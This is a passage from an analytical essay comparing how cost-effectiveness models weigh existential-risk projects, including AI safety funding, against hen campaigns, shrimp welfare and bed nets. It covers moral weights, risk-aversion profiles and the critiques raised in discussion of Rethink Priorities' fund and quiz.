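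Longer horizons favor existential risk projects. In a companion report, Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Duffy counted the benefits of preventing a catastrophe for a set number of years. When that period was 100 to 1,000 years, the existential risk projects were about as good as the hen campaigns. When it was 10,000 to 100,000 years, they were between five and a hundred times as good as the best animal projects.

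### Hens and shrimp

The strongest competitors are animal projects, not bed nets. Duffy valued the animal projects using welfare ranges, which estimate how intense an animal's good and bad experiences can be compared with a human's. She used one set based on Rethink Priorities' research and a much lower set for sceptics. In the first, if the animals are sentient, a hen's range averages 0.29 of a human's and a shrimp's averages 0.44. In the second, the ranges run from 0.01 to 0.04 for hens and from 0.001 to 0.01 for shrimp. In both sets, hens have about a 90% chance of being sentient and shrimp about 40%.

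The last two columns below use her results and the same 1.2 trillion life-years to show how much an existential risk project would need to reduce risk to match each animal project.

| Project | DALYs per $1,000, Rethink Priorities' weights | DALYs per $1,000, low weights | Basis points per $1 billion to match, Rethink Priorities' weights | Basis points per $1 billion to match, low weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
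| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 1,132 | 73 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Less ammonia for shrimp | 1,471 | 18.5 | 12 | 0.15 |
| Stunning shrimp | 38 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.004 |

With Rethink Priorities' weights, none of scenarios 1 to 9 beats the hen campaigns or the ammonia project. Scenarios 4 to 9 are within a factor of ten of the hen campaigns, and scenarios 1 to 3 are more than ten times worse. Even scenario 10, which Duffy thought implausible, is only 7.5 times as good as the hen campaigns.

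With the low weights, the hen campaigns lose more than 90% of their value, and every scenario from 3 upwards beats them. But among the scenarios Duffy did not call implausible, only 7 and 9 are more than ten times as good as the hen campaigns. The ammonia project falls to about the level of bed nets, and stunning shrimp falls below everything else. So even if a donor thinks Rethink Priorities' weights are far too high, existential risk work has only a modest lead over the hen campaigns, unless $1 billion reduces the risk by more than about 6 basis points.

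Some of Duffy's assumptions favour existential risk projects, and others favour animal and health projects. She gave existential risk projects a positive expected effect in every scenario, limited the size of backfires, and assumed at least a 20% chance that $100 million would change the risk, whereas the user who looked up the 2023 model's settings for a large AI project found a 2.7% chance of any effect. She also assumed that the animal and health projects could do little harm, and that hen campaigns had become only 20% to 60% less effective than past ones, compared with 70% in the later estimate of 10 hens per dollar. She did not model diminishing returns for any project. When she used scoring rules that penalise failure or harm, the riskier scenarios fell much further.

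The study also counts animals inconsistently. Duffy gave hens value when a campaign improves their lives, but gave animals no value when she worked out what human survival is worth. If humanity survives, it will presumably keep farming animals. One reader of the study estimated that farmed animals now suffer 4.64 times as much as humans enjoy life. If that is right and farming continues unchanged, the next 150 years would contain more suffering than happiness, and preventing extinction would do harm over Duffy's horizon. This is one person's estimate and farming may well change, but donors who use high animal weights for hen campaigns also need to consider farmed animals when they value survival.

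### A government's cost-benefit test

Economists usually compare safety spending with the things people would otherwise buy, not with bed nets. US government agencies estimate how much Americans will pay for small reductions in their chance of dying and convert this into a value per life saved. If people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the value is $10 million.

Shulman and Thornley applied this method to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They combined Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a 17% risk, which is 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. AI accounts for about 1% per decade.

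They then listed measures for the United States government to fund over ten years. These include better protective equipment and vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control, AI safety research and AI policy work. They put the total cost below $400 billion and assumed that the measures would lower the risk of a global catastrophe that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

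- A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of 9 billion people kills an American with a probability of about 5/9, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
- At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the government pays everything now and the benefit arrives in ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

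The measures pass the test even if the government counts only Americans alive today, who receive about $517 billion of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which makes the benefit more than five times the cost. With a higher value per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over twenty times the cost.

Their 17% risk does not appear in that calculation. It only makes a reduction of 0.1 points believable, by showing that there is enough risk to reduce. A drop of 0.1 points is about a twentieth of the decade's risk, and 0.5 points is more than a quarter, which is a lot to expect from measures that mostly concern pandemics. They defend the lower figure by imagining a large set of worlds that match our evidence and arguing that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates the assumption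 clearly but adds no evidence for it.

A charitable donor would reach a different verdict from the same figures. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million expected lives worldwide, at $80,000 each, and a reduction of 0.5 points lowers the cost to $16,000 each. Both are excellent value for a government that pays $7 million to save an American, but a donor can save a life with bed nets for $3,000 to $5,000.

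### Jones's optimal budget

Stanford economist Charles Jones began *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans lost about 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If that risk falls within two decades and money could eliminate it, spending about 5% of GDP a year would be justified.

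His model adds an estimate of how well the money works. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within ten years, which Jones considers conservative, since AI researchers give averages above 10% for some versions of the question. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP removes half of the removable half. Future generations count for nothing. An approximate formula shows how the pieces fit:

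> share of GDP to spend ≈ (removable risk × value of remaining life) − 1 ÷ (fraction removed by a year's GDP × number of years)

The removable risk is 0.5%, and the remaining life of an average American ten years from now is worth about 120 years of consumption today, so the first term is 0.6. The second is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10), or 0.2. Subtracting the second from the first gives 40% of GDP, which is too large for the approximation to hold. The exact solution is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and wide ranges for the other inputs. The average optimal share was 8.1%, but in a third of the simulations the best amount was zero. With the risk anywhere from 0% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the proportion with a best amount of zero fell to about 13%.

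These percentages look far too high, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. By Jones's figures, this lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, and a third of a percentage point of 120 years is 0.4 years, so the cost is about four times the benefit. This seems to be because the model counts ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk but only one year of lost consumption.

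If the model counted the cost of all ten years of spending, the first dollars in the baseline would return about 42 cents each, and the best amount to spend would be zero. Spending would be worthwhile only if the ten-year risk exceeded about 2.4%, or if spending a year's GDP could remove more than about 80% of the removable risk. The result is therefore much more sensitive to the probability of catastrophe than Jones suggests. Someone who accepts his assumptions about effectiveness should spend nothing if they think the risk is 1%, but a good deal if they think it is 5%. The simpler calculation at the start of his paper avoids this problem, but it assumes that money can remove the whole risk.

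### The same unknown in every model

To compare the models, we can convert their assumptions into basis points of risk reduction per $1 billion. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an earlier estimate included in the table, assumed a 1% extinction risk this century and a project that removes a hundredth of that risk for $1 billion a year. Its average cost was $9,200 per year of life saved, compared with about $50 for Duffy's bed nets. The conversion for Jones uses an American GDP of about $29 trillion.

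| Model | Probability of catastrophe | Basis points removed per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Duffy, scenarios 1 to 9 | Not specified | 0.15 to 7.2 |
| Shulman and Thornley | 17% in a century, including 10% for AI | 0.025 to 0.125 |
| *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* | 1% in a century | 0.01 |
| Jones, baseline | 1% in ten years, AI only | 0.001 |

The three probabilities differ by a factor of less than twenty when expressed as risk per decade, but the assumed effects of money differ by a factor of several thousand. Whether an existential risk project beats bed nets therefore depends on the assumed effect of money. With Duffy's 1.2 trillion life-years at stake, a project as effective as Jones assumes would do less than a hundredth as much good per dollar as bed nets. Jones could still recommend spending because he compares it with the purchases of rich people, who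 value a life at $10 million.

Diminishing returns might explain part of the gap. Duffy considered a $100 million project, Shulman and Thornley a $400 billion programme, and Jones spending in the trillions, and the assumed effect per dollar falls in that order. The first grants in a neglected field could remove far more risk per dollar than the average dollar in a national budget. But nobody fitted these figures to a common curve. Duffy relied on what people in the field consider plausible, Shulman and Thornley on their own judgement, and Jones on a wide range of assumed values.

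Parts of a programme can also differ greatly from its average. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion of their budget for AI safety and governance, and they don't estimate separately how much that spending would reduce the risk. If it produced half of their preferred reduction of 0.5 percentage points, it would reduce the risk by 2.5 basis points per $1 billion and pass Duffy's threshold. If it produced a hundredth, it would reduce the risk by 0.05 basis points per $1 billion and do less good than bed nets.

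## Weighing animals against people

In Duffy's study, whether hen campaigns ranked above existential risk projects depended on how much a hen's welfare counted. The weight a donor gives to a hen or a shrimp is partly a claim about biology and partly a moral choice, and the models treat the two separately.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst it can feel, as a fraction of the same difference for a person. If people's welfare ranges from −50 to 50 and hens' from −5 to 5, a hen's welfare range is 10%.

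Treating a welfare range as a moral weight requires two further assumptions, hedonism and unitarianism, which Rethink Priorities makes and calls controversial. Hedonism is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. Unitarianism is the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. A donor who thinks a person's pain matters more than an equally intense pain in a hen can accept the 10% figure and still use a lower moral weight.

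The probability of moral status is the chance that an animal's welfare matters at all, which for most people depends on whether the animal can feel anything. In the 2026 model, each worldview has a separate probability and a "conditional" moral weight, which applies if the animal matters. To explain the split, Rethink Priorities contrasts helping a chicken that has a 50% chance of feeling pain, which is a gamble, with helping one that certainly suffers half as much as a person, which is not.

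Suppose a project averts 100 years of chicken suffering. If chickens have a 50% chance of moral status, and a moral weight of 1 if they do, the project is worth either 100 human years or nothing. If their weight is certain to be 0.5, it is worth 50. The expected value is the same in both cases, so a donor who maximises expected value will be indifferent between them, but a donor who dislikes wasting money will prefer the second. Helping more chickens does not reduce the chance that the project is worth nothing, because if one chicken feels nothing, the others presumably feel nothing either.

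### How the Moral Weight Project reached its figures

The philosopher Bob Fischer led Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project from 2021 to 2023, with a team that included comparative psychologists, fish welfare researchers and entomologists. Nobody can measure how intense a hen's pain is, so the team looked for indirect signs. It started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as motivating an animal or helping it learn or choose between options. Under each theory, animals that represent the world in more detail, make more complex decisions or have richer emotions might have more intense experiences.

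*The Welfare Range Table* lists more than 90 such traits and records whether published research suggests that each of 11 farmed species has them. One is the ability to stop a habit that no longer earns a reward and switch to another. The team then used several models to turn these findings into welfare ranges and ran a Monte Carlo simulation across the models. It left out one model that could look rigged in favour of animals and another that was missing too much data.

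The team then adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than people do. One possible sign of this is how fast a light can flicker before it looks steady to them. The team thought there was a 70% chance that species differ in this way and a 40% chance that flicker rates track the difference, so it applied only part of the correction. It then multiplied the result by the probability that the species is sentient (able to feel).

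The table gives the results as fractions of a human's welfare range. The means come from a technical note, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, whose medians differ very slightly from those in the table.

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.326 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.175 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 0.136 |
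| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.19 |

For chickens the mean and the median agree, but for shrimp the mean is about six times the median. A donor who maximises expected value should use the mean, which makes shrimp look much better than the more widely quoted median of 0.031 does. These figures already include the probability of sentience, so anyone who enters them in the 2026 model as conditional weights and then applies a probability of moral status discounts the animals twice.

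A chicken's welfare range of 0.332 compares the intensity of chickens' and people's experiences at a given moment. It ignores how long each lives, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. In an example from Rethink Priorities, a person who lives for 80 years has 16 times the total capacity for welfare of an animal that has a welfare range of 0.5 and lives for 10 years.

Rethink Priorities calls the estimates placeholders. It is more confident, at 65%, that the farmed vertebrates it studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of a human's, if they are sentient and hedonism is true. Bees also score higher than salmon. The team finds this implausible but left the scores alone because it had no principled way to correct them.

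Critics pointed out that the literature review found few traits that animals lack, although many of the traits seem unlikely in many species. Rethink Priorities called this a good objection and said it did not know how large a discount it justifies. However, the team also counted a lack of research against an animal. It estimated that rejecting hedonism would lower the figures by about two thirds at most, because pleasure and pain matter a great deal on nearly every theory of welfare. In a Rethink Priorities post announcing the project's book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, Fischer summarised the main result by saying that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than ours. The book keeps the basic method and revises some of the figures.

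### From a hen's year to a human year

Published figures are enough to convert a donation to hen campaigns into human units:

1. At 10 hens per dollar, the estimate behind the 2026 model, $1,000 improves the lives of 10,000 hens. Suppose each spends one year in better housing.
2. In Rethink Priorities' illustration, a caged hen is halfway from neutral to the worst she can feel, and a cage-free hen is a quarter of the way. The change therefore averts a quarter of a year of the worst suffering per hen, or 2,500 years in total.
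3. Multiplying by the median welfare range of 0.332 gives the equivalent of 830 DALYs averted per $1,000.

That is about 43 times Duffy's figure of 19.1 for bed nets, and not far from her 1,132 for hen campaigns. The inputs are very uncertain. The published range of 3.6 to 29 hens per dollar gives 300 to 2,400 DALYs, and the 5th to 95th percentile range for a chicken's welfare gives 5 to 2,170. The two points on the scale in step 2 are illustrative, not measured, and halving the gap between them would halve the result.

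The hens-per-dollar estimate may also be too high. Commenting on Rethink Priorities' report on the fund's first distribution, Vasco Grilo noted that the team had applied its 70% cut to only one of the two estimates it combined. He thought the other should also be cut, but by less. Cutting both by 70% would still leave about 5 hens per dollar and 415 DALYs per $1,000. An older Rethink Priorities study, *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, counted pledges that charities won between 2005 and 2018, including pledges about chickens raised for meat. Ten hen-years per dollar is near the bottom of its range.

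Step 3 assumes that the best and worst experiences are equally far from neutral. Rethink Priorities warns that this assumption matters and gives an example in which people range from 0 to 100 and chickens from −9 to 1. It says the gain per hen would then be 0.225 DALYs a year instead of 0.025 (at a welfare range of 10%). That looks like an error, because a quarter of 9 is 2.25 and a year of full human health is now worth 100, so the gain is 0.0225, slightly less than 0.025. The assumption about people matters more. If people ranged from −90 to 10 and hens from −5 to 5, a healthy human year would be worth only 10, and the same reform would avert 0.125 DALYs per hen.

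### Why this number settles so many comparisons

Hen campaigns affect many animals at low cost and have a fairly high chance of success, which campaigners can track by counting the companies that stop buying eggs from caged hens. By contrast, the 2023 model's placeholder settings gave a very large AI project only a 2.7% chance of having any effect. When a model leaves out the far future, its ranking can therefore depend on how much weight it gives a hen relative to a person.

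At a 10% extinction risk, the hypothetical AI programme yields 240 healthy life-years per $1,000, counting only people alive now. Hen campaigns match this at a hen weight of about 0.1. At the median weight of 0.332, the AI programme would match the hen campaigns only if the risk were about 35%, while at a weight of 0.01 it would match them at a risk of 1%. Two donors who agree about AI can therefore rank the projects differently because they weight hens differently, and the published range for chickens is wide enough for this to happen at almost any estimate of AI risk.

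If a model gives the far future full weight, it estimates that AI work yields 10³¹ or more life-years per $1 million, which outscores hen campaigns even if a hen counts for far more than a person. Animal weights therefore affect an allocation only through worldviews that heavily discount the far future, ignore it, or distrust small chances of enormous benefits.

### The animal share of the fund

At launch, the Cross-Cause Fund's recommended split allocated 46% to animal welfare funds. Rethink Priorities explains the large share partly by the number of animals, since most of the individuals that can plausibly suffer are not human, and partly by the low cost of helping each one. It adds that the results of animal projects are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks and depend less on long chains of speculation.

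People can observe that hens have left their cages, but not how much better the hens feel or how much that matters. Few steps link a hen campaign to its results, but the value of those results relative to helping people is very uncertain. With AI work, donors mostly doubt whether the money has any effect.

There are several reasons why the model doesn't give animals the whole budget. Some worldviews in the model place a high value on future people, which favours work on catastrophic risks, and others give animals very little weight. The animal funds also run out of excellent opportunities sooner than the global health funds, so past some point another dollar does more good elsewhere. Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in the weights of shrimp and other invertebrates can shift the animal allocation substantially, because there are so many of these animals.

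### The gap between zero and 0.1%

The Donor Compass quiz begins by asking how much animals matter. In the discussion under Rethink Priorities' launch announcement, Grilo objected that the lowest answer gives animals no weight and the next gives a shrimp 0.1% of a human's moral weight. He thought the first unreasonable because it requires certainty that no animal is sentient. The second is about a thousand times too high for someone who thinks welfare ranges are proportional to the number of neurons, since a shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a person and so would get a weight of 0.0001%.

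Grilo suggested weighting an animal by its number of neurons relative to a human's, raised to a power between 0 and 2. A power of 1 makes the weight proportional to the number of neurons. A power of 0.188 roughly reproduces the figures in Fischer's book and gives a shrimp about 7% of a human's weight. The quiz's figure of 0.1% for a shrimp corresponds to a power of 0.5, which is already a fairly sceptical view.

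Davis agreed that more low options could be valuable. He said the team had simplified the quiz after feedback from early testers, and that people with detailed views about animals should use the advanced mode. Grilo answered that the default options should cover the range of reasonable disagreement, and named himself, Laing, Philip Trammell and the philosopher William MacAskill as people whose views fall into the gap. Grilo is right about the defaults, because people who take a four-question quiz are the least likely to open an advanced mode.

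The missing option probably changes little for shrimp. Scaling Duffy's figure for the ammonia project down to a weight of 0.1% gives about 8 DALYs per $1,000, which is already less than half of what bed nets achieve. It matters more for hens, because hen campaigns yield 5 DALYs per $1,000 at a weight of 0.002, the bottom of Rethink Priorities' range, which is less than bed nets achieve, but 25 at a weight of 0.01, which is more.

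Rethink Priorities doubts that neuron counts should be the only guide to welfare, but includes them among the models behind its estimates. Averaging across models gives a shrimp a weight of a millionth only if one is nearly certain that every other model is wrong, because even 1% credence in a weight of 0.03 adds 0.0003 to the average, which is 300 times as much. This argument favours Rethink Priorities' approach for donors who average over their uncertainty, but it is less persuasive to donors who refuse to let a small credence in a high figure determine the result.

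Grilo also asked whether the fund would support research to narrow these uncertainties, such as more work on comparing species. Laura Duffy, replying for the team, said the model does not yet include any research funds but may later. Much of the ranking depends on a 400-fold range for a hen, so such research could be among the more useful things to fund.

### Ants, termites and consistency

Grilo also objected that cage-free campaigns affect animals that campaigners do not intend to help. Changing hens' housing changes how much feed they need, which changes how much land farmers cultivate and therefore how many ants and termites live in the soil. Using the welfare ranges in Fischer's book, Grilo estimated that the campaigns affect soil ants and termites much more than they affect hens. He did not know whether this effect was good or bad, so he could not tell whether the campaigns do good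 overall.

When Duffy replied that the team had no framework for such effects, Grilo pointed out that the Donor Compass already assigns weights to invertebrates other than shrimp and counts effects more than 500 years away, which are at least as uncertain. Laing would instead have left out both the soil animals and the distant future.

Davis added that he did not want deeply uncertain side effects to dominate the results for every project. This is a weak reason to leave them out, because an uncertain effect can still be larger than everything else. His better reason is that including side effects only where somebody has estimated them would make causes look better or worse depending on what data was available.

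Grilo acknowledged that the effects on soil animals might be negligible, but he thought this would also imply a very low value for projects that help farmed invertebrates, such as stunning shrimp before slaughter. A donor who gives shrimp a substantial weight because they may be sentient needs a reason to give ants almost none. An effect that is equally likely to be good or bad cancels out for a donor who maximises expected value, but not for one who gives extra weight to the chance of doing harm.

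### Who chose the weights

Nick Laing, the reader who worried about the research team's make-up, had asked the AI model Claude to rank the researchers' interests from their published work. He reported that half of the team had been strong advocates of animal welfare work, that two had been deeply involved in the Moral Weight Project, and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health.

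In the replies under Rethink Priorities' announcement, Davis said that the people on Laing's list were not the main contributors. Carmen van Schoubroeck, who led the project, began as a global health researcher, and Davis had started a global health charity and managed the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Laing objected that the website didn't mention this and that he had reasonably assumed the listed team was responsible. Davis also confirmed that two former Rethink Priorities staff work at the Lead Exposure Action Fund, one of the eight funds in the model.

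Davis compared the complaint to finding that many GiveWell staff had worked on malaria and concluding that this was why GiveWell recommends malaria charities. GiveWell might have hired them because malaria matters. He added that people who work on catastrophic risks find Rethink Priorities too friendly to animals, while some animal advocates find it too friendly to the other two causes. Complaints from every side are weak evidence of balance, since an organisation that leans one way can still disappoint people on all sides.

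Davis's better argument is that most inputs affect the allocation in ways that are hard to predict, which makes the result hard to skew deliberately. He said animal weights are an exception because the direction of their effect is obvious, but noted that anyone can look them up and object. An outsider who objects, however, has little to compare the weights with. Laing observed that a single moral weights project connects animal welfare to human welfare in these models, and the organisation that ran it also runs the fund.

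## Attitudes to risk and doubt about the far future

Two donors can agree about the probability of an AI catastrophe, how much money would change it, and the moral weight of a hen, and still fund different projects. One may accept a 99% chance of achieving nothing if the potential benefit is large enough, while the other refuses. They may also disagree about whether anybody can predict a grant's effects a thousand years from now. The 2026 model takes both attitudes as inputs, and Rethink Priorities thinks they matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness in deciding where to give.

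### One gamble, three kinds of caution

Suppose a donor must choose between two projects. The malaria project will certainly save 10 people. The disaster project will save 1,200 people if a town floods, which has a 1% chance of happening, and will otherwise achieve nothing. The disaster project saves 12 people on average, so a donor who maximises expected value chooses it.

A donor who wants to avoid the worst outcomes gives extra weight to bad possibilities. One way to do this is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function is the probability itself, the result is the ordinary expected value. Squaring the probability represents a cautious donor. With the malaria project, the worst case is 1,200 deaths and there is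 a 99% chance of avoiding it, so the score is −1,200 + 0.99² × 1,200, or −23.9. With the disaster project, 10 people die of malaria for certain, so the score is −10. The disaster project leads by about 14, compared with 2 under ordinary expected value.

A donor who wants to make a difference looks only at what the donation changes, and dislikes the risk that it changes nothing or does harm. For this donor, the disaster project is a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people. Squaring 1% gives 0.01%, so the project scores 0.12, compared with 10 for the malaria project.

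Some donors dislike unknown odds, an attitude economists call ambiguity aversion. Such a donor worries that nobody knows the 1%. Suppose it is the average of two equally credible estimates, 0.1% and 1.9%, under which the disaster project saves an expected 1.2 and 22.8 people respectively. If the donor puts three quarters of the weight on the lower estimate, the weighted average is 6.6 people, and the project does worse than the malaria project. But if the donor cares mainly about how the world turns out, 1.9% is the more worrying estimate, and giving it extra weight favours the disaster project.

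Squaring probabilities represents strong caution. A difference-making donor who does this would give up saving 10 lives for certain in exchange for a chance of saving 1,000 only if that chance were at least 10%, whereas a donor who maximises expected value would accept a 1% chance.

Knowing that a donor is "risk-averse" tells us very little about what they think of AI safety. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* says that small amounts of risk aversion tend to favour global health and animal welfare. That is true of aversion to making no difference, but aversion to the worst outcomes can favour existential risk work instead. Hayley Clatterbuck, a philosopher on the same research team, makes a more careful claim in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024): risk-averse rules sometimes favour existential risk work more robustly than expected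 value does, and sometimes favour global health.

### Nine projects under several rules

Laura Duffy's 2023 risk aversion report for Rethink Priorities applied these attitudes to nine projects. Five were bed nets, road safety laws in poor countries, hen campaigns, and two shrimp projects. The other four aimed to reduce existential risk and came in two types. The "risky" type had a larger expected effect, but was less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire than the "conservative" type. Duffy modelled each type twice, with benefits lasting either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years. To score aversion to the worst outcomes, she used eight states of the world, covering every combination of hens suffering greatly or not, shrimp suffering greatly or not, and humanity losing its future or not.

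The table gives some of her results in powers of ten per $1,000. A 3 means at least 1,000 units of good, and a −3 means the project does harm on that scale. The units differ between rules, so only values in the same column can be compared.

| Project | Expected value | Make a difference, moderate | Unknown odds, mild | Unknown odds, strong | Avoid the worst, moderate | Avoid the worst and unknown odds, strong |
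|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential risk project, 10,000+ years | 5 | −5 | 3 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative existential risk project, 10,000+ years | 4 | −3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky existential risk project, 100+ years | 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative existential risk project, 100+ years | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hen campaigns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Less ammonia for shrimp | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
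| Bed nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a weak difference-making attitude rules out all four existential risk projects that Duffy modelled. She illustrates the threshold with a choice between saving 10 people for certain and taking a chance of saving 1,000. A 1% chance would save 10 people on average, but donors who would need at least a 3% chance should reject all four projects.

The most important disagreement is in the second row, where the conservative project with long-lasting benefits does a great deal of good under the rules for unknown odds and a great deal of harm under the difference-making rule. The difference-making rule credits a project only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, which is very unlikely for any single project. For unknown odds, Duffy counted a lower probability of catastrophe as a benefit in itself, and the conservative project very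 probably lowers it. A fairly cautious donor who would be satisfied to have made extinction slightly less likely can therefore still fund this project. Even for this donor, the value of the risky project falls sharply under strong caution, because the project might increase the risk.

Aversion to the worst outcomes helped existential risk work less than the flood example suggests. The risky, long-lasting project leads the hen campaigns by two orders of magnitude under expected value, but by only one in the "avoid the worst" column. Billions of hens in cages are also one of the bad states to avoid, so helping them gains value under this rule too.

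Risk attitudes also affect how projects within the same cause compare. Lobbying for road safety laws has about a 24% chance of success and roughly the same expected value as bed nets, but a low to moderate preference for making a difference cuts its relative score by at least half.

Hen campaigns scored best overall, with a negative score only at the strongest setting of one rule. This result depends on leaving out side effects, such as those on soil animals. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' launch announcement, Michael St Jules argued that counting them would make most projects for farmed animals look worse than doing nothing under a rule that weighs harms more heavily than benefits. Duffy's estimates for existential risk projects included the possibility of a large accidental harm, while those for hen campaigns mostly did not.

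### Discounting the best outcomes

The launch version of the 2026 model offered eight risk profiles, rules that turn a fund's simulated results into one score. The neutral profile takes the plain average. "Downside critical" multiplies every harm by five. Another family of profiles, inspired by the philosophers Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Williamson's weighted linear utility, gives less weight to benefits and more weight to harms as they get larger. All the profiles in Rethink Priorities' guide score the change a fund makes, not how the world turns out. The model therefore has no direct setting for a donor whose chief aim is to avoid the worst outcomes, the attitude under which AI safety does best in the flood example.

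The profile that matters most for AI work is "upside skeptical", which discounts the most optimistic results. The model ranks a fund's simulated outcomes from worst to best and gives full weight to everything up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, an outcome at percentile p gets the weight

> e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

The weight is 22% at the 98th percentile, 5% at the 98.5th, 1% at the 99th, and zero from the 99.9th up. The model then divides the total by the average weight, about 0.978, so that reducing the weight on the highest percentiles does not shrink everything else.

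In its walkthrough, Rethink Priorities publishes fund scores for a donor who cares only about humans and gives effects beyond 500 years a tenth of full weight. The two columns differ only in risk profile.

| Fund | Neutral | Upside skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
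| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

GiveWell's score falls by about 1% and the lead fund's by 9%. All three catastrophic-risk funds become harmful, and the AI fund becomes the worst by a factor of more than fifty. A donor with $10 million who would give everything to Sentinel Bio under the neutral profile would now give everything to GiveWell.

### How a good average turns negative

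Discounting a project's benefits can make its score negative only if the project sometimes does harm. With the settings quoted earlier, the 2023 model's large AI project succeeds in 1.89% of simulations, backfires in 0.81% and does nothing in the rest. If a success is worth 100 units and a backfire loses 30, the neutral score is +1.65.

1. In a ranking from worst to best, the successes take up the top 1.89%, so all of them lie above the 98.1th percentile. The upside-skeptical profile gives the lowest-ranked success 15% of full weight and the highest-ranked ones nothing.
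2. The successes now contribute 0.05 units instead of 1.89.
3. The backfires are at the bottom of the ranking, where every outcome keeps its full weight, so they still subtract 0.24.
4. The total is −0.19, or −0.20 after the correction for average weight.

The project would have scored +0.05 without backfires. Under "downside critical" it scores +0.68, because the benefit is more than five times the harm. It scores −1.19 under the profile that combines both adjustments.

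A negative score doesn't imply that the most likely outcome is harmful, although Rethink Priorities explains the negative scores by saying that the model treats that outcome as slightly harmful. In this example, the most likely outcome is that nothing happens, and successes are more than twice as common as backfires.

The published scores also give a rough estimate of the value that the profile removed, if both columns come from the same simulations. On that assumption, the AI fund's best outcomes, which the profile cut, contributed about +2.76 × 10³¹, and its remaining outcomes about −2.65 × 10³¹. For Sentinel Bio, the figures are about +1.17 × 10³¹ and −0.05 × 10³¹. The AI fund's best outcomes are worth more than twice as much as Sentinel Bio's. But its risk-neutral score is about ten times lower, because modelled harms cancel about 96% of the benefit.

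This makes the AI fund's neutral score fragile. If the net loss in the remaining outcomes were about 4% larger, the score would be negative even without any risk aversion. Nobody can estimate the harms of AI grants to within 4%, and a simulation that depends on rare draws may not reproduce its own average that closely. Clatterbuck's warning against looking only at the upside of existential risk projects is quite relevant here. Clatterbuck argues that the chance and size of a backfire become decisive unless a project removes a very large amount of risk per dollar.

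The upside-skeptical profile also discounts extreme benefits but not extreme harms. Most of the size of both comes from the value of the far future, which multiplies the benefit of saving humanity and the harm of dooming it, so a donor who distrusts claims about enormous futures has the same reason to distrust both. St Jules suggested a rule that discounts extreme benefits and harms symmetrically. Applied to the example above, with the same weights mirrored at the bottom of the ranking, it gives a score of about +0.05. The project goes from good to nearly worthless, which seems to express doubt more accurately than calling it harmful.

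In the current version, Rethink Priorities separates "skeptical profiles", which reflect distrust of the most extreme simulated results, from "risk profiles", which penalise a chance of failure or harm. This change is useful because distrust of an estimate is a belief about the modellers, and a donor can hold it while being willing to take risks.

### Cluelessness and wash-out

A donor can doubt the far future in a more basic way, by doubting whether today's grants have any predictable effect on it.

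Wash-out is the possibility that effects fade, or that the future is smaller than the modellers assumed. A safety law might lapse after twenty years, or a rival group might have found the same technique a little later. The effect is still good, but smaller.

Cluelessness means having no grounds for calling an action's distant effects good or bad on balance. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves separates simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, a donor's trip to the bank delays a few cars, changing who meets whom and which children are born. There is no more reason to expect a tyrant among those children than a great doctor, so the possibilities cancel out, and Greaves argues that such cases pose no problem for decisions. In a complex case, there are real reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. A grant that persuades one country to slow its AI companies might buy time for safety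 research, or it might hand the lead to a more careless rival. Treating these outcomes as equally likely would be as arbitrary as assigning them any other probabilities.

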